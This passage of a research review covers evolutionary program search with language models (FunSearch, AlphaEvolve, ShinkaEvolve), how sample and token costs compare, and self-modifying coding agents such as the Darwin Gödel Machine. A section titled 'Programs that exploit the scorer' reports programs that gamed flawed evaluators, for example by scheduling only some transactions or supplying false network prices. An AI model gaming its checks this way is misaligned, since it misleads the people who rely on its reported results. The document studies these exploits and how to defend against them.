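Learning the new knowledge damaged an unrelated skill. Mixing in ordinary conversations limited the damage, and on-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, repaired most of what remained. A system can always keep an old copy of itself to serve as the teacher, but this method adds another round of training after each round of learning.

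A model can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then tried to teach it to check claims. Its accuracy on the new task fell to almost zero within 40 steps and stayed there, although the original model could learn the task.

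One remedy is to store less in the weights. *Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (Hooker, 2026) lists what to store in the weights and what to store outside them among the most promising research questions. Tiwari and colleagues combine GEPA with reinforcement learning. Before each block of six training steps, GEPA searches for several good prompts for the current model, and the next rollouts use them. Task-specific advice can then stay in the prompts, so the weights need to change less.

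On two tasks, the combination matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the training steps. On mathematics, it took about 70% of the steps. The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in steps, because each cycle also includes a search for prompts, which requires its own rollouts and calls to a second model. The weights also stayed closer to the original. At equal scores, the model's predictions had moved up to 70% less than under reinforcement learning alone, and a model trained this way on mathematics could still learn to check claims.

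Tiwari and colleagues then switched tasks every 200 steps during a single run, from checking claims to predicting the output of programs and then to physics. On the programming task, reinforcement learning alone improved from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the combined method reached 39.8%. This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can get stuck as early as the second task, although three tasks is a short sequence for a system meant to improve indefinitely.

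## How does evolutionary program search get by on few trials?

GEPA improves an AI system by rewriting its prompt. Evolutionary program search applies a similar idea to code. Each program it runs and scores counts as one sample. The first well-known system of this kind took around a million samples to set a mathematical record. ShinkaEvolve set a record on a different problem with 150 samples.

### The basic loop

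To start a search, a researcher supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, a piece of code that runs a program and scores the result. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent program from an archive of earlier attempts, along with a few others as examples.
2. A language model reads these programs and writes a new version of the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
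4. The program goes into the archive with its score.

The language model can be wrong most of the time because the evaluator filters out its bad ideas. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used this loop to make what they believe was the first discovery by a language model on an established open problem. Their system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, worked on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

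FunSearch searched for a program that generates the points rather than for the points themselves. The researchers wrote a program that adds points one at a time in order of priority, and the language model rewrote only the short function that sets the priorities. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, and the model wrote the next version. A set of 512 points in eight dimensions is a list of 4,096 numbers, but a few dozen lines of code can generate it. Good solutions often have a pattern, and short programs tend to produce patterned results, so searching programs avoids many useless candidates.

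Even so, FunSearch needed about a million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the eight-dimensional search 140 times, and only four runs found the 512-point set. Counting only the samples in a successful run therefore understates how many it takes to succeed.

The same researchers also measured how much the language model contributed. On a related problem, the goal was to find a collection of 3,003 vectors, and two of five runs succeeded after trying up to about 2.5 million programs each. When the researchers replaced the language model with random changes to the code, no run came within 240 vectors of the goal, even after more than 50 million programs. The model's pretrained knowledge of how people write code therefore saved a very large number of trials.

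### From millions of programs to thousands

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) report that AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, needs only thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch needed millions. FunSearch used a small, fast model to rewrite one function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve uses much stronger models, which can edit whole files of several hundred lines, and its prompts can include scores, error messages, equations and research papers. The researchers removed the main components one at a time on a matrix-multiplication task. Results got worse without the archive of earlier programs, without the background information in the prompt and with only a small model. These tests show that each part helps, but not how much each contributed to the reduction in samples.

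AlphaEvolve needs fewer programs than FunSearch but can spend more compute on each one. FunSearch needed each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating each AlphaEvolve program. A thousand evaluations of that length would take as much computing time as a million six-minute evaluations. To limit waste, AlphaEvolve can test programs in stages, running the long tests only on programs that pass the easy ones.

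Much of AlphaEvolve's sample efficiency in mathematics comes from having each program run its own search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) describes a "search mode" in which the language model writes a program that looks for a solution instead of one that constructs it. The program gets a limited time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and is scored on the best solution it finds. One slow call to a language model can thus start a fast conventional search through millions of candidates, but only the program counts as a sample.

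Search mode also lets the method change as the solution improves. The programs that score best early in a run make large improvements to crude solutions, while those that score best later make fine adjustments. The final result may come from a chain of specialised programs, none of which could have found it alone.

In its first tests, on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49.

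A stronger language model usually needs fewer samples, but it may still cost more overall. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on a fairly simple problem. The cheap one needed about twice as many calls, but its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower. If the calls were of similar length, it cost 7 to 15 times less in total. Repeated runs with the cheapest model beat the best published result for a few dollars. But on a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

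Mixing models can work better than using only the strongest one, perhaps because weaker models suggest different approaches. An example in Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* sends 90% of calls to a fast Gemini model and 10% to a more capable one.

### AlphaEvolve's gains on Google's own systems

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that assigns incoming jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a short scoring rule in a simulator, using past workloads. Once in service, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

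In a second project, AlphaEvolve improved a kernel (a low-level routine that runs on AI chips) used to multiply matrices during Gemini's training. It found a better rule for dividing large multiplications into smaller blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. The work took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering.

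AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another core routine in language models, by 32% in one important configuration. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's AI chips, although other design software later found the same improvement independently.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from a year later, reports several more gains. In the company's Spanner database, AlphaEvolve reduced the data written to storage for each request by 20%. It also suggested compiler changes that made software take up nearly 9% less storage. Klarna, a payments company and outside customer, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

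These problems suit the method well because a computer can score each solution, and Google runs the code so often that even a small improvement is valuable. Gemini wrote the changes that cut training time by 1%, so that result is also a case of a model improving its own training.

### How ShinkaEvolve chooses what to try

ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's open-source system, uses the same loop but is more selective about which programs it writes and runs. It divides its archive into islands, separate populations that start from the same program and evolve in parallel. This keeps one early success from taking over the whole search. Programs can occasionally move between islands, but the best program on each island stays there, so the islands remain different. The circle-packing run used two islands with no migration.

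Within an island, the system chooses a parent at random, giving each program a weight:

w = sigmoid(λ × (fitness − median)) × 1/(1 + children)

Fitness is the program's score, and the median is taken over the island's programs. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a program at the median. Children are the new versions that the search has already made from that program. The setting λ controls how strongly the search favours high scores, and it was 10 for circle packing. Here is an invented island with three programs:

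| Fitness | Children | Sigmoid part | Children part | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.731 | 0.2 | 0.146 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 4% |

The search is most likely to pick the second-best program next, because it has already tried four changes to the best program and none to the second-best. Once the second-best has three children, its weight falls to 0.125 and the best program becomes the most likely pick again, if nothing else in the archive has changed. The weakest program keeps a small chance of being picked, in case changes to it could eventually lead to a better program.

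The effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores. If all programs score within 0.01 of the median, the sigmoid part stays between 0.475 and 0.525, and the choice depends almost entirely on the number of children.

After choosing a parent program, ShinkaEvolve adds several others to the prompt as inspiration. In circle packing, it prompted for a small edit 45% of the time, a full rewrite 45% of the time and a combination of two programs 10% of the time.

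Before running a new program, the system checks whether it is too similar to earlier ones. An embedding model turns the code into a list of numbers, and the system compares that list with those of the other programs on the island using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, since changing one number can transform a program's behaviour. If the difference is trivial, the system discards the program without running it. This avoids an evaluation, but the system still has to call models to write and judge the program.

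The filter doesn't remove all repetition. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

ShinkaEvolve also learns which language model to call. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while paying for every try. The method, UCB1, favours models with a high average reward but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The reward for a new program is

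exp(max(gain, 0)) − 1

Gain is the improvement over the parent or the initial program, whichever scored higher. The reward is 0 for no improvement, 1.72 for a gain of 1 and 6.39 for a gain of 2, so large jumps count for more than steady small steps. The formula makes little difference late in a search, when gains are a few hundredths and the reward is almost equal to the gain.

Finally, the system keeps a scratchpad that works much like GEPA's reflections. Every ten generations in the circle-packing run, a small model summarised the recent programs, noted which strategies had worked and wrote up to five recommendations for later prompts.

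ShinkaEvolve writes its proposals one after another, so each can use all the results available at that point. *ShinkaEvolve* notes that a version with parallel proposals processed more programs in a given time, but based them on an out-of-date archive. Georgiev and colleagues found a similar trade-off between speed and sample count in AlphaEvolve, where runs with 20 parallel threads set a record much sooner than runs with two, but made more model calls in total.

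### Four experiments

Sakana AI tested the system on four kinds of problem:

| Experiment | Generations | One evaluation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 150 | Run a program that arranges circles | New record |
| Mathematics scaffold | 75 | Answer 30 questions three times | Beat hand-designed scaffolds |
| ALE-Bench | 50 per problem | Run a program on a contest's public tests | Average score up about 2.3% |
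| Balancing loss | 30 | Train a model on 2.1 billion tokens | Task performance up 1.73% on average |

The circle-packing task is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, compared with 2.63586 for AlphaEvolve and 2.634 for the best result before that. ShinkaEvolve's winning program starts with the circles in a spiral, improves their positions with a standard optimisation method, and sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to escape a local optimum. Like AlphaEvolve's programs in search mode, it tries many arrangements each time it runs.

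The figure of 150 samples depends on how strictly the evaluator checks the solution. The evaluator in the main run tolerated errors of up to one millionth. Sakana AI then made the solution exact by shrinking every radius by one hundred-millionth, which barely changed their sum. With an exact check throughout, the search needed more samples and reached 2.635978, still above AlphaEvolve's score.

The second search was for a scaffold to help GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, answer questions from the AIME mathematics competition. Each scaffold could make up to ten model calls per question, and the best one used seven: three to produce solutions in different styles, three to criticise them and one to write the final answer. This scaffold also improved the scores of three other models. It helped more on questions from 2025 than on those from 2023, which the models may already have seen in training.

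Each evaluated scaffold answered 30 questions three times. With one scaffold per generation, the search used 6,750 attempts at questions and up to 67,500 model calls. Although it ran for few generations, it made about as many attempts as GEPA did in some of its tests.

On ALE-Bench, a benchmark of past AtCoder programming contests, ShinkaEvolve started from the best programs ALE-Agent had written for ten problems. In one contest, the task was to draw a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. ShinkaEvolve made the program faster by storing fish counts, and added a move that finds a fish on the wrong side of the boundary and shifts the nearest edge. The new program would have finished second in the contest instead of fifth.

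The search used each contest's public tests. Sakana AI then scored the winning program on private tests and found little sign of overfitting. Pelleriti and colleagues later found a clear case of overfitting in their own runs, where ShinkaEvolve improved its public score on one contest but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

**Training a sparse model.** The parts of a sparse model are known as experts. A component called the router chooses which of them process each token, and it can fall into the habit of using the same few. Developers discourage this by adding a balancing loss to the training objective. For N experts, the standard version in each layer is

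N × Σ (share of tokens sent to the expert × average probability the router gives it)

This equals 1 when the router uses all experts equally. But if it ignores two of 64 experts and divides the tokens evenly among the rest, the loss rises only to 1.03. ShinkaEvolve added a second term to catch such cases:

0.1 × s × Σ max(0, τ − share of tokens sent to the expert)

The threshold τ is 0.064/N, or 0.1% of the tokens for 64 experts. An expert above the threshold adds nothing to the new term. The multiplier s rises from 0.5 when the router spreads its probabilities evenly to 1.5 when it concentrates them on one expert. The term is therefore strongest when some experts are idle and a few others dominate.

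To score each proposed loss, the researchers trained a model with 556 million parameters, of which 82 million were active for each token. They then tested the winning loss on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 29 billion tokens. In *ShinkaEvolve*, the winning loss reduced inefficient routing by 5.81% and improved performance on seven benchmarks by an average of 1.73%. The advantage was larger when the balancing loss had more weight in training.

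The new term is very small. With two unused experts out of 64, it adds about 0.0001, while the standard loss rises by 0.03. Repeated training runs would help show whether such a small term caused the improvement. Sakana AI also cautions that the two models had similar designs and that its training budget was limited.

Using few samples saved a lot of compute here. With N as the number of active parameters, the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 10¹⁸ operations per evaluated program and 3 × 10¹⁹ for the whole search. A method that needed thousands of programs would have used over 30 times as much. The search took less compute than one training run of the larger model, which used 7 × 10¹⁹ operations.

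ShinkaEvolve also helped a team win the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve in Action* describes how the team used it to improve a solver for mapping mazes. The search began with the team's own code and ran 320 trials for about $60. According to *ShinkaEvolve*, the time to solve a maze with 24 rooms fell from 127 seconds to 13.

### Which parts save samples?

Sakana AI tested the three main components on circle packing. For parent selection, always starting from the best program gave fast early progress but soon got stuck. Always starting from the initial program did worst. The weighted choice of parent kept improving and finished ahead of both.

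The novelty filter also helped substantially. Almost all of its benefit came from comparing embeddings, and the language model that judged close cases added little.

The evidence that choosing among models helps is weaker. The bandit method did better than picking models at random, which did better than using GPT-5 Nano alone. But *ShinkaEvolve* calls the bandit's advantage over random choice slight in one place and significant in another. GPT-5 Nano is also a small model, so using several models may have worked better partly because some of them were stronger.

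In the other experiments, Sakana AI switched off the bandit method for the mathematics scaffolds and the novelty filter for ALE-Bench, so neither component can explain the results where it was off. Different systems also suit different problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents another open-source system, reports better results than ShinkaEvolve and a third system on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

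### Where the method stops working

A person still has to write the objective and the evaluator. The method also needs a numerical score that shows partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give theorem proving as a poor fit for FunSearch, because a half-finished proof is hard to score. ShinkaEvolve's settings are fixed before a run, and the system can do little to adjust the balance between improving good programs and exploring new ones.

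Starting from a strong program can save many samples, but it can also limit the search. On ALE-Bench, ShinkaEvolve mostly made detailed improvements to ALE-Agent's algorithms and seldom replaced them, although the best human solutions were much better. Sakana AI suggests that the search may have overfitted to its starting point. It hopes that later versions will set their own objectives, which ShinkaEvolve can't yet do.

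## Do the savings hold when every token is counted?

ShinkaEvolve set its circle-packing record with 150 programs, but that number leaves out the tokens used to write each one, including the earlier programs in every prompt. A simpler method would repeatedly ask for a program, giving only the task description each time, and keep the best result. If this does as well with the same money or the same number of tokens, the evolutionary search reduces the number of programs needed without reducing the resources used.

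### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the research there as an intern.

- Independent sampling: the model writes each program from the task description alone and knows nothing of earlier attempts.
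- Sequential conditioned sampling: the model writes 20 programs at a time. Each prompt after the first batch includes three programs from the previous batch, picked at random from those that ran without errors. After ten batches the search starts again from nothing.

Neither method favours high-scoring programs. Each used Gemini 2.5 models on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's tests, with a budget of $20 per problem. For ShinkaEvolve, $20 paid for 500 to 800 generations.

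| Result against ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 problems | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 problems | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve scored highest in circle packing, with 2.63598 against 2.63590 for sequential sampling and 2.632 for independent sampling. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve about ten, because independent calls can run in parallel. But ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the results are closer to a tie than to a win for the simple methods.

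The simple methods also did well when the number of programs was equal. With 50 programs each, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten past AtCoder contests. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's small edits make slow progress in a short run, or that working on one program at a time commits it too early to a poor approach.

### Hints and problem statements

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing states the best known result, suggests using circles of different sizes and recommends an optimisation library. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that added almost no expert knowledge. Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the people who wrote the prompt probably deserve some of the credit for the 150-program record.

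The same hints made both simple methods worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that the prompt was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Comparing methods that each have their own prompt therefore partly compares the prompts.

The way a person states the problem can matter even more. One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, is to find how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a formula with four terms. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled the formula to reduce numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

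None of the search programs could have made that change, because the formula was part of the evaluator. Such systems can produce new programs indefinitely, but only within a space that a person has defined.

### Scores that depend on luck

In the search for mathematics scaffolds, testing a scaffold costs far more than writing one, so a method that needs fewer trials would be especially valuable. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, independent sampling tested 50 scaffolds and ShinkaEvolve tested about 60. Each method chose its best scaffold using AIME questions from 2024, and the researchers then tested that scaffold on questions from 2025.

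Every scaffold found by automated search lost more than ten points between the two years. Majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer over several attempts at the same question, lost only about five. It also beat all the evolved and sampled scaffolds on the 2025 questions, although *ShinkaEvolve* reports that its scaffold beat majority voting.

The likely reason is noise, since each score rested on only 90 answers. When a search picks the highest of 50 or 60 such scores, it selects partly for luck. After ten fresh evaluations of each winner, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

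Reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would take more than 60 attempts per question, over 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues instead retested only the most promising fifth of the scaffolds, which was cheaper. With this change, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. A search that needs few trials may therefore still need to repeat its best ones many times.

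### One run or forty

Luck also affects comparisons between evolutionary methods. Researchers usually run each method once, or at most three times. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. The methods were OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for selecting programs; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes.

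The ranking often changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task that scores plans for broadcasting data by their transfer cost, the worst method in a single run became the best over 40:

| Method | Expected score from one run | Best score from 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

Scores are in thousandths, and higher is better. EvoX's results evidently vary more, which is a disadvantage if you can run it only once but an advantage if you can run it 40 times.

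The best way to divide a budget into runs also varied. On PRISM, a task about scheduling work for language-model servers, Oved and colleagues found that with about 800 proposals, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Fixing the length of a run by habit can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is. This also applies to the single ShinkaEvolve runs in the comparison with simple baselines.

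### What a proposal costs

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same IBM researchers (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) then switched from counting proposals to counting tokens. They used the logs of 600 runs to add up the tokens used to produce every program. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a proposal took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and the task, while a program from independent sampling took 4,100 to 6,000. On average, one proposal used as many tokens as 5.7 independent samples.

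Most of the difference comes from the prompt, which contains the program to improve and part of the archive. Both grow during a run, so later proposals take more tokens than earlier ones. Failed calls and the extra calls that some methods use to guide the search add to the total. AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve are both evolutionary methods, but on one task AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many tokens per proposal as OpenEvolve.

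Oved and colleagues then compared evolution with independent sampling at equal numbers of proposals and at equal numbers of tokens, after removing programs that had exploited errors in the scoring. The table gives evolution's best score divided by that of sampling, with the range across the three methods:

| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
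| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When evolution and sampling used the same number of tokens, their results differed by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. Evolution was ahead in all but one of those 12. The exception was the Heilbronn problem, where evolution won by 23 to 28%. The goal in that problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that improving a good program many times in succession helps on this task, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is nearly as good.

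Counting tokens changed the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. Independent sampling had almost stopped improving, so giving it about six times as many attempts made little difference. The last doubling of samples improved its best circle-packing score by less than 0.01% and its Cloudcast score by 3.6%.

A small percentage difference can also matter. AlphaEvolve beat the previous circle-packing record by 0.07%, so even a 1% advantage is more than ten times as large as that improvement. Sampling may therefore be enough for someone who wants a good packing but not a record.

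Oved and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favours sampling in one respect. They had 8,000 independent attempts per task and stopped each comparison when those ran out. By then they had used only about a fifth of the data from the evolutionary runs, whose scores were still rising. Evolution's advantage with a larger budget is therefore probably greater than the table suggests.

How much evolution helps also depends on the language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, its advantage was 1 to 7% on circle packing and 17 to 26% on Heilbronn, close to the earlier results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team tried on the other three tasks, the average advantage at equal tokens was 30%, with 53 to 59% on Cloudcast. Nobody can yet predict how much evolution will help on a given task without trying it with the model in question.

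### Sharing the prompt

If long prompts make each proposal use many tokens, one remedy is to get several programs from each prompt. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the model write up to seven different programs in one call. It raises that number when the search is stuck and lowers it when the search is making steady progress.

Yang and colleagues compared TurboEvolve with OpenEvolve on eight tasks, using two Gemini models. For the same number of evaluated programs, TurboEvolve made 73% fewer calls and cost 71% less on average. It also ended with the better score in 13 of the 16 comparisons. So better search design can save money as well as samples. But the researchers did not test independent sampling from the task description, so their results don't show whether evolution is worth its remaining extra cost.

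Prices also may not reflect compute. A model uses about as much compute to read a token as to write one, so the total token count is a fair guide to compute. But companies charge less for reading than for writing, and much less for text their servers recently processed and stored. Evolutionary search mostly adds text for the model to read, so it may look better when measured in dollars than in tokens.

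### Programs that exploit the scorer

The largest advantage in the original IBM data came from an evaluation error. In the transaction-scheduling task, a program must order 300 database transactions, in three groups of 100, so that they finish quickly. The evaluator checked that the program didn't schedule any transaction twice, but not that it scheduled them all. One AdaEvolve program scheduled only one transaction from each group and scored 21,277, while the best valid programs scored about 4,400.

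This exploit gave AdaEvolve a score five times that of independent sampling. When Oved and colleagues excluded it, the advantage fell to 2%. The exploit was the best program in only three of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task, but a researcher who keeps the best result from 40 runs will pick it every time. Selection also spreads the exploit within a run. In the worst case, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

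Other evaluators had different gaps:

- On Cloudcast, a program could give the simulator its own false prices for the network links. Running the program again reproduced the false score, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the problem.
- On PRISM, 22 of 120 runs had a best program that answered just 2% of requests. A separate check kept these programs out of the results.
- The evaluators for circle packing and Heilbronn triangles checked the whole solution, and the team found no exploits there.

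Checking needn't take much compute. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only when it would have become the best so far, so each run needed about six checks instead of 200. Beck and colleagues also found programs exploiting the evaluator for a problem about sums and differences of sets, and they tightened their checks.

Running more trials raises the chance of finding an exploit as well as a good program. Using fewer samples reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since AdaEvolve found its exploit early in the run. For a system that improves itself, the evaluator's quality may matter more than the number of trials.

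### How much of the machinery is necessary?

Hill Sampling, a method from Beck and colleagues, always edits the best program found so far. It has no archive, makes no attempt to preserve variety and never mixes programs. On circle packing with no overlap allowed, it used an open model with 20 billion parameters and reached 2.635983085, slightly above the best result in earlier papers.

Hill Sampling beat repeated edits to the starting program on circle packing, so carrying improvements forward does help. On the Erdős overlap problem, Beck and colleagues also tried keeping several good programs, choosing varied ones, running separate populations and showing the model each program's output, but none of these additions helped. In ShinkaEvolve's own tests, by contrast, a search that always edited the best program soon got stuck. The difference may be that Hill Sampling tries up to 512 edits before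 it moves on, so it gets variety from the number of attempts.

The record took 14 rounds of 512 attempts, or 7,168 in all, nearly 50 times ShinkaEvolve's 150. It used about 36 hours of H100 time, which would cost about $73 at $2 an hour, roughly the rate in the Slowrun contest. Gideoni and colleagues put the cost of ShinkaEvolve's record run at about $12. The simple method is easier to build and reached a slightly better score, but in this rough comparison it saved neither samples nor money. Beck and colleagues say sample efficiency was not their goal.

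A direct comparison came in November, in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026). Pirazzini and Lange used ShinkaEvolve, whose development Lange also led, to write faster programs for least squares, the standard way to fit a linear relationship to data. A search of 200 proposals cost about $10 and typically took three hours. On a large particle physics dataset, the resulting program was twice as fast as the best existing one they tested.

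On one test task, ShinkaEvolve made the starting program 1.71 times faster, and the best of 200 independent samples made it 1.48 times faster. ShinkaEvolve's program was therefore about 16% faster than the best sample, and on a second task the difference was 15%. But the comparison gave each method 200 programs rather than the same number of tokens. If each ShinkaEvolve proposal again took as many tokens as six samples, sampling could have had about 1,200 attempts for the same number of tokens.

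The evolutionary result also depended on the setup. When Pirazzini and Lange divided the second task's 200 programs between two separate ShinkaEvolve runs, the best result was worse than that of independent sampling. Sampling depended on the setup too. With a basic starting program and less background in the prompt, it never improved on that program.

### Counting what is scarce

Defenders of sample-efficient search can reply that tokens are the wrong unit when testing a program takes more resources than writing it. A laboratory should count whatever it is short of, which might be compute, money, time or access to a physical experiment.

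For compute, the break-even point is easy to calculate. Let e be the compute for one evaluation, p the compute for an evolutionary proposal and s the compute for an independent sample. Evolution saves compute if sampling would need more than

(e + p) / (e + s)

times as many programs to reach the same result. When evaluations take almost no compute, this is p/s, or about 6. When they dominate, it approaches 1, and nearly every trial saved is compute saved.

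Suppose that the language model has 100 billion active parameters, a proposal takes 30,000 tokens and an independent sample takes 5,000. At 2 operations per parameter and token, a proposal takes 6 × 10¹⁵ operations and a sample takes 10¹⁵. The result then depends on the evaluation:

| Evaluation | Operations | How many times more programs sampling must need |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on one processor core, at 10 billion operations a second | 3 × 10¹² | 6.0 |
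| As much compute as a proposal | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 |
| Training ShinkaEvolve's small sparse model | 10¹⁸ | 1.005 |

In the last row, the search for a better balancing loss, writing the proposal takes less than 1% as much compute as the training run, so evolution would save compute if it needed even 1% fewer trials than sampling. A better model or a longer prompt would also be worth its extra tokens if it avoided a single failed training run.

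This calculation shows that saving trials would be valuable. It doesn't show that evolution saves them, because Sakana AI didn't test how well 30 independent samples would have done on the balancing loss. In the scaffold experiments, where evaluations were also the main expense, independent sampling did as well as ShinkaEvolve with slightly fewer evaluations.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a system can save evaluations. Its language model is an agent that can run its own experiments before it submits a program for official evaluation. On one task, packing items into bins as they arrive, an agent generated 400 test sequences, measured where the existing rule wasted space and tuned a new rule on those sequences, without seeing the official test cases.

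They compared the system with OpenEvolve on two scheduling and packing tasks, using three language models. In five of the six cases, it matched OpenEvolve's final result within 20 official evaluations, while OpenEvolve ran for 180 iterations. A version that couldn't run experiments did no better than OpenEvolve, so the saving came from the experiments.

Peng and colleagues' agent replaced official evaluations with unofficial ones, and the effect on cost depended on the model. On the packing task, an average run with a DeepSeek model cost $1.08, compared with $3.06 for OpenEvolve. With a GLM model, the agent cost $4.48 and OpenEvolve $0.69. The agent resends its growing conversation with every call, and DeepSeek charges a tenth as much as GLM's provider for text already stored on its servers. The agent would be most useful where the official evaluation is a long training run and a quick experiment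 can predict its result. If the quick experiment is a poor guide, the agent would still need the full run.

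## Do agents that rewrite their own code keep improving?

AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve improve programs that solve a given problem, but their search procedure stays the same. A coding agent could edit its own scaffold, since the scaffold is also a program, and those edits might make it better at making further edits. Several systems named after the Gödel machine test this idea.

### From proof to testing

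In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that works on a task while searching for mathematical proofs about its own code. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. The proof must also show that making this change now is better than continuing to look for another. Every change is therefore globally optimal, within the limits the logician Kurt Gödel found on what a formal system can prove.

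Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool, which might help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the model's training and the task. The paper's system therefore tries each change and measures the result. This makes self-modification practical, but it takes many trials, and the evidence that a change helps is only as reliable as the test.

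### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A run starts with one simple agent. It has a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The system then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The formula is the one ShinkaEvolve later used, except that the midpoint is a fixed score of 50%. An agent that scores 50% starts with about ten times the weight of one that scores 20%. Once it has ten working children, an untried 20% agent becomes the more likely choice.
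2. Diagnose a weakness. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement.
3. Edit the code. The parent makes the improvement to a copy of its own codebase, which becomes a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it may go on to 50 more, and the strongest agents in one of the two experiments attempted another 140.
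5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

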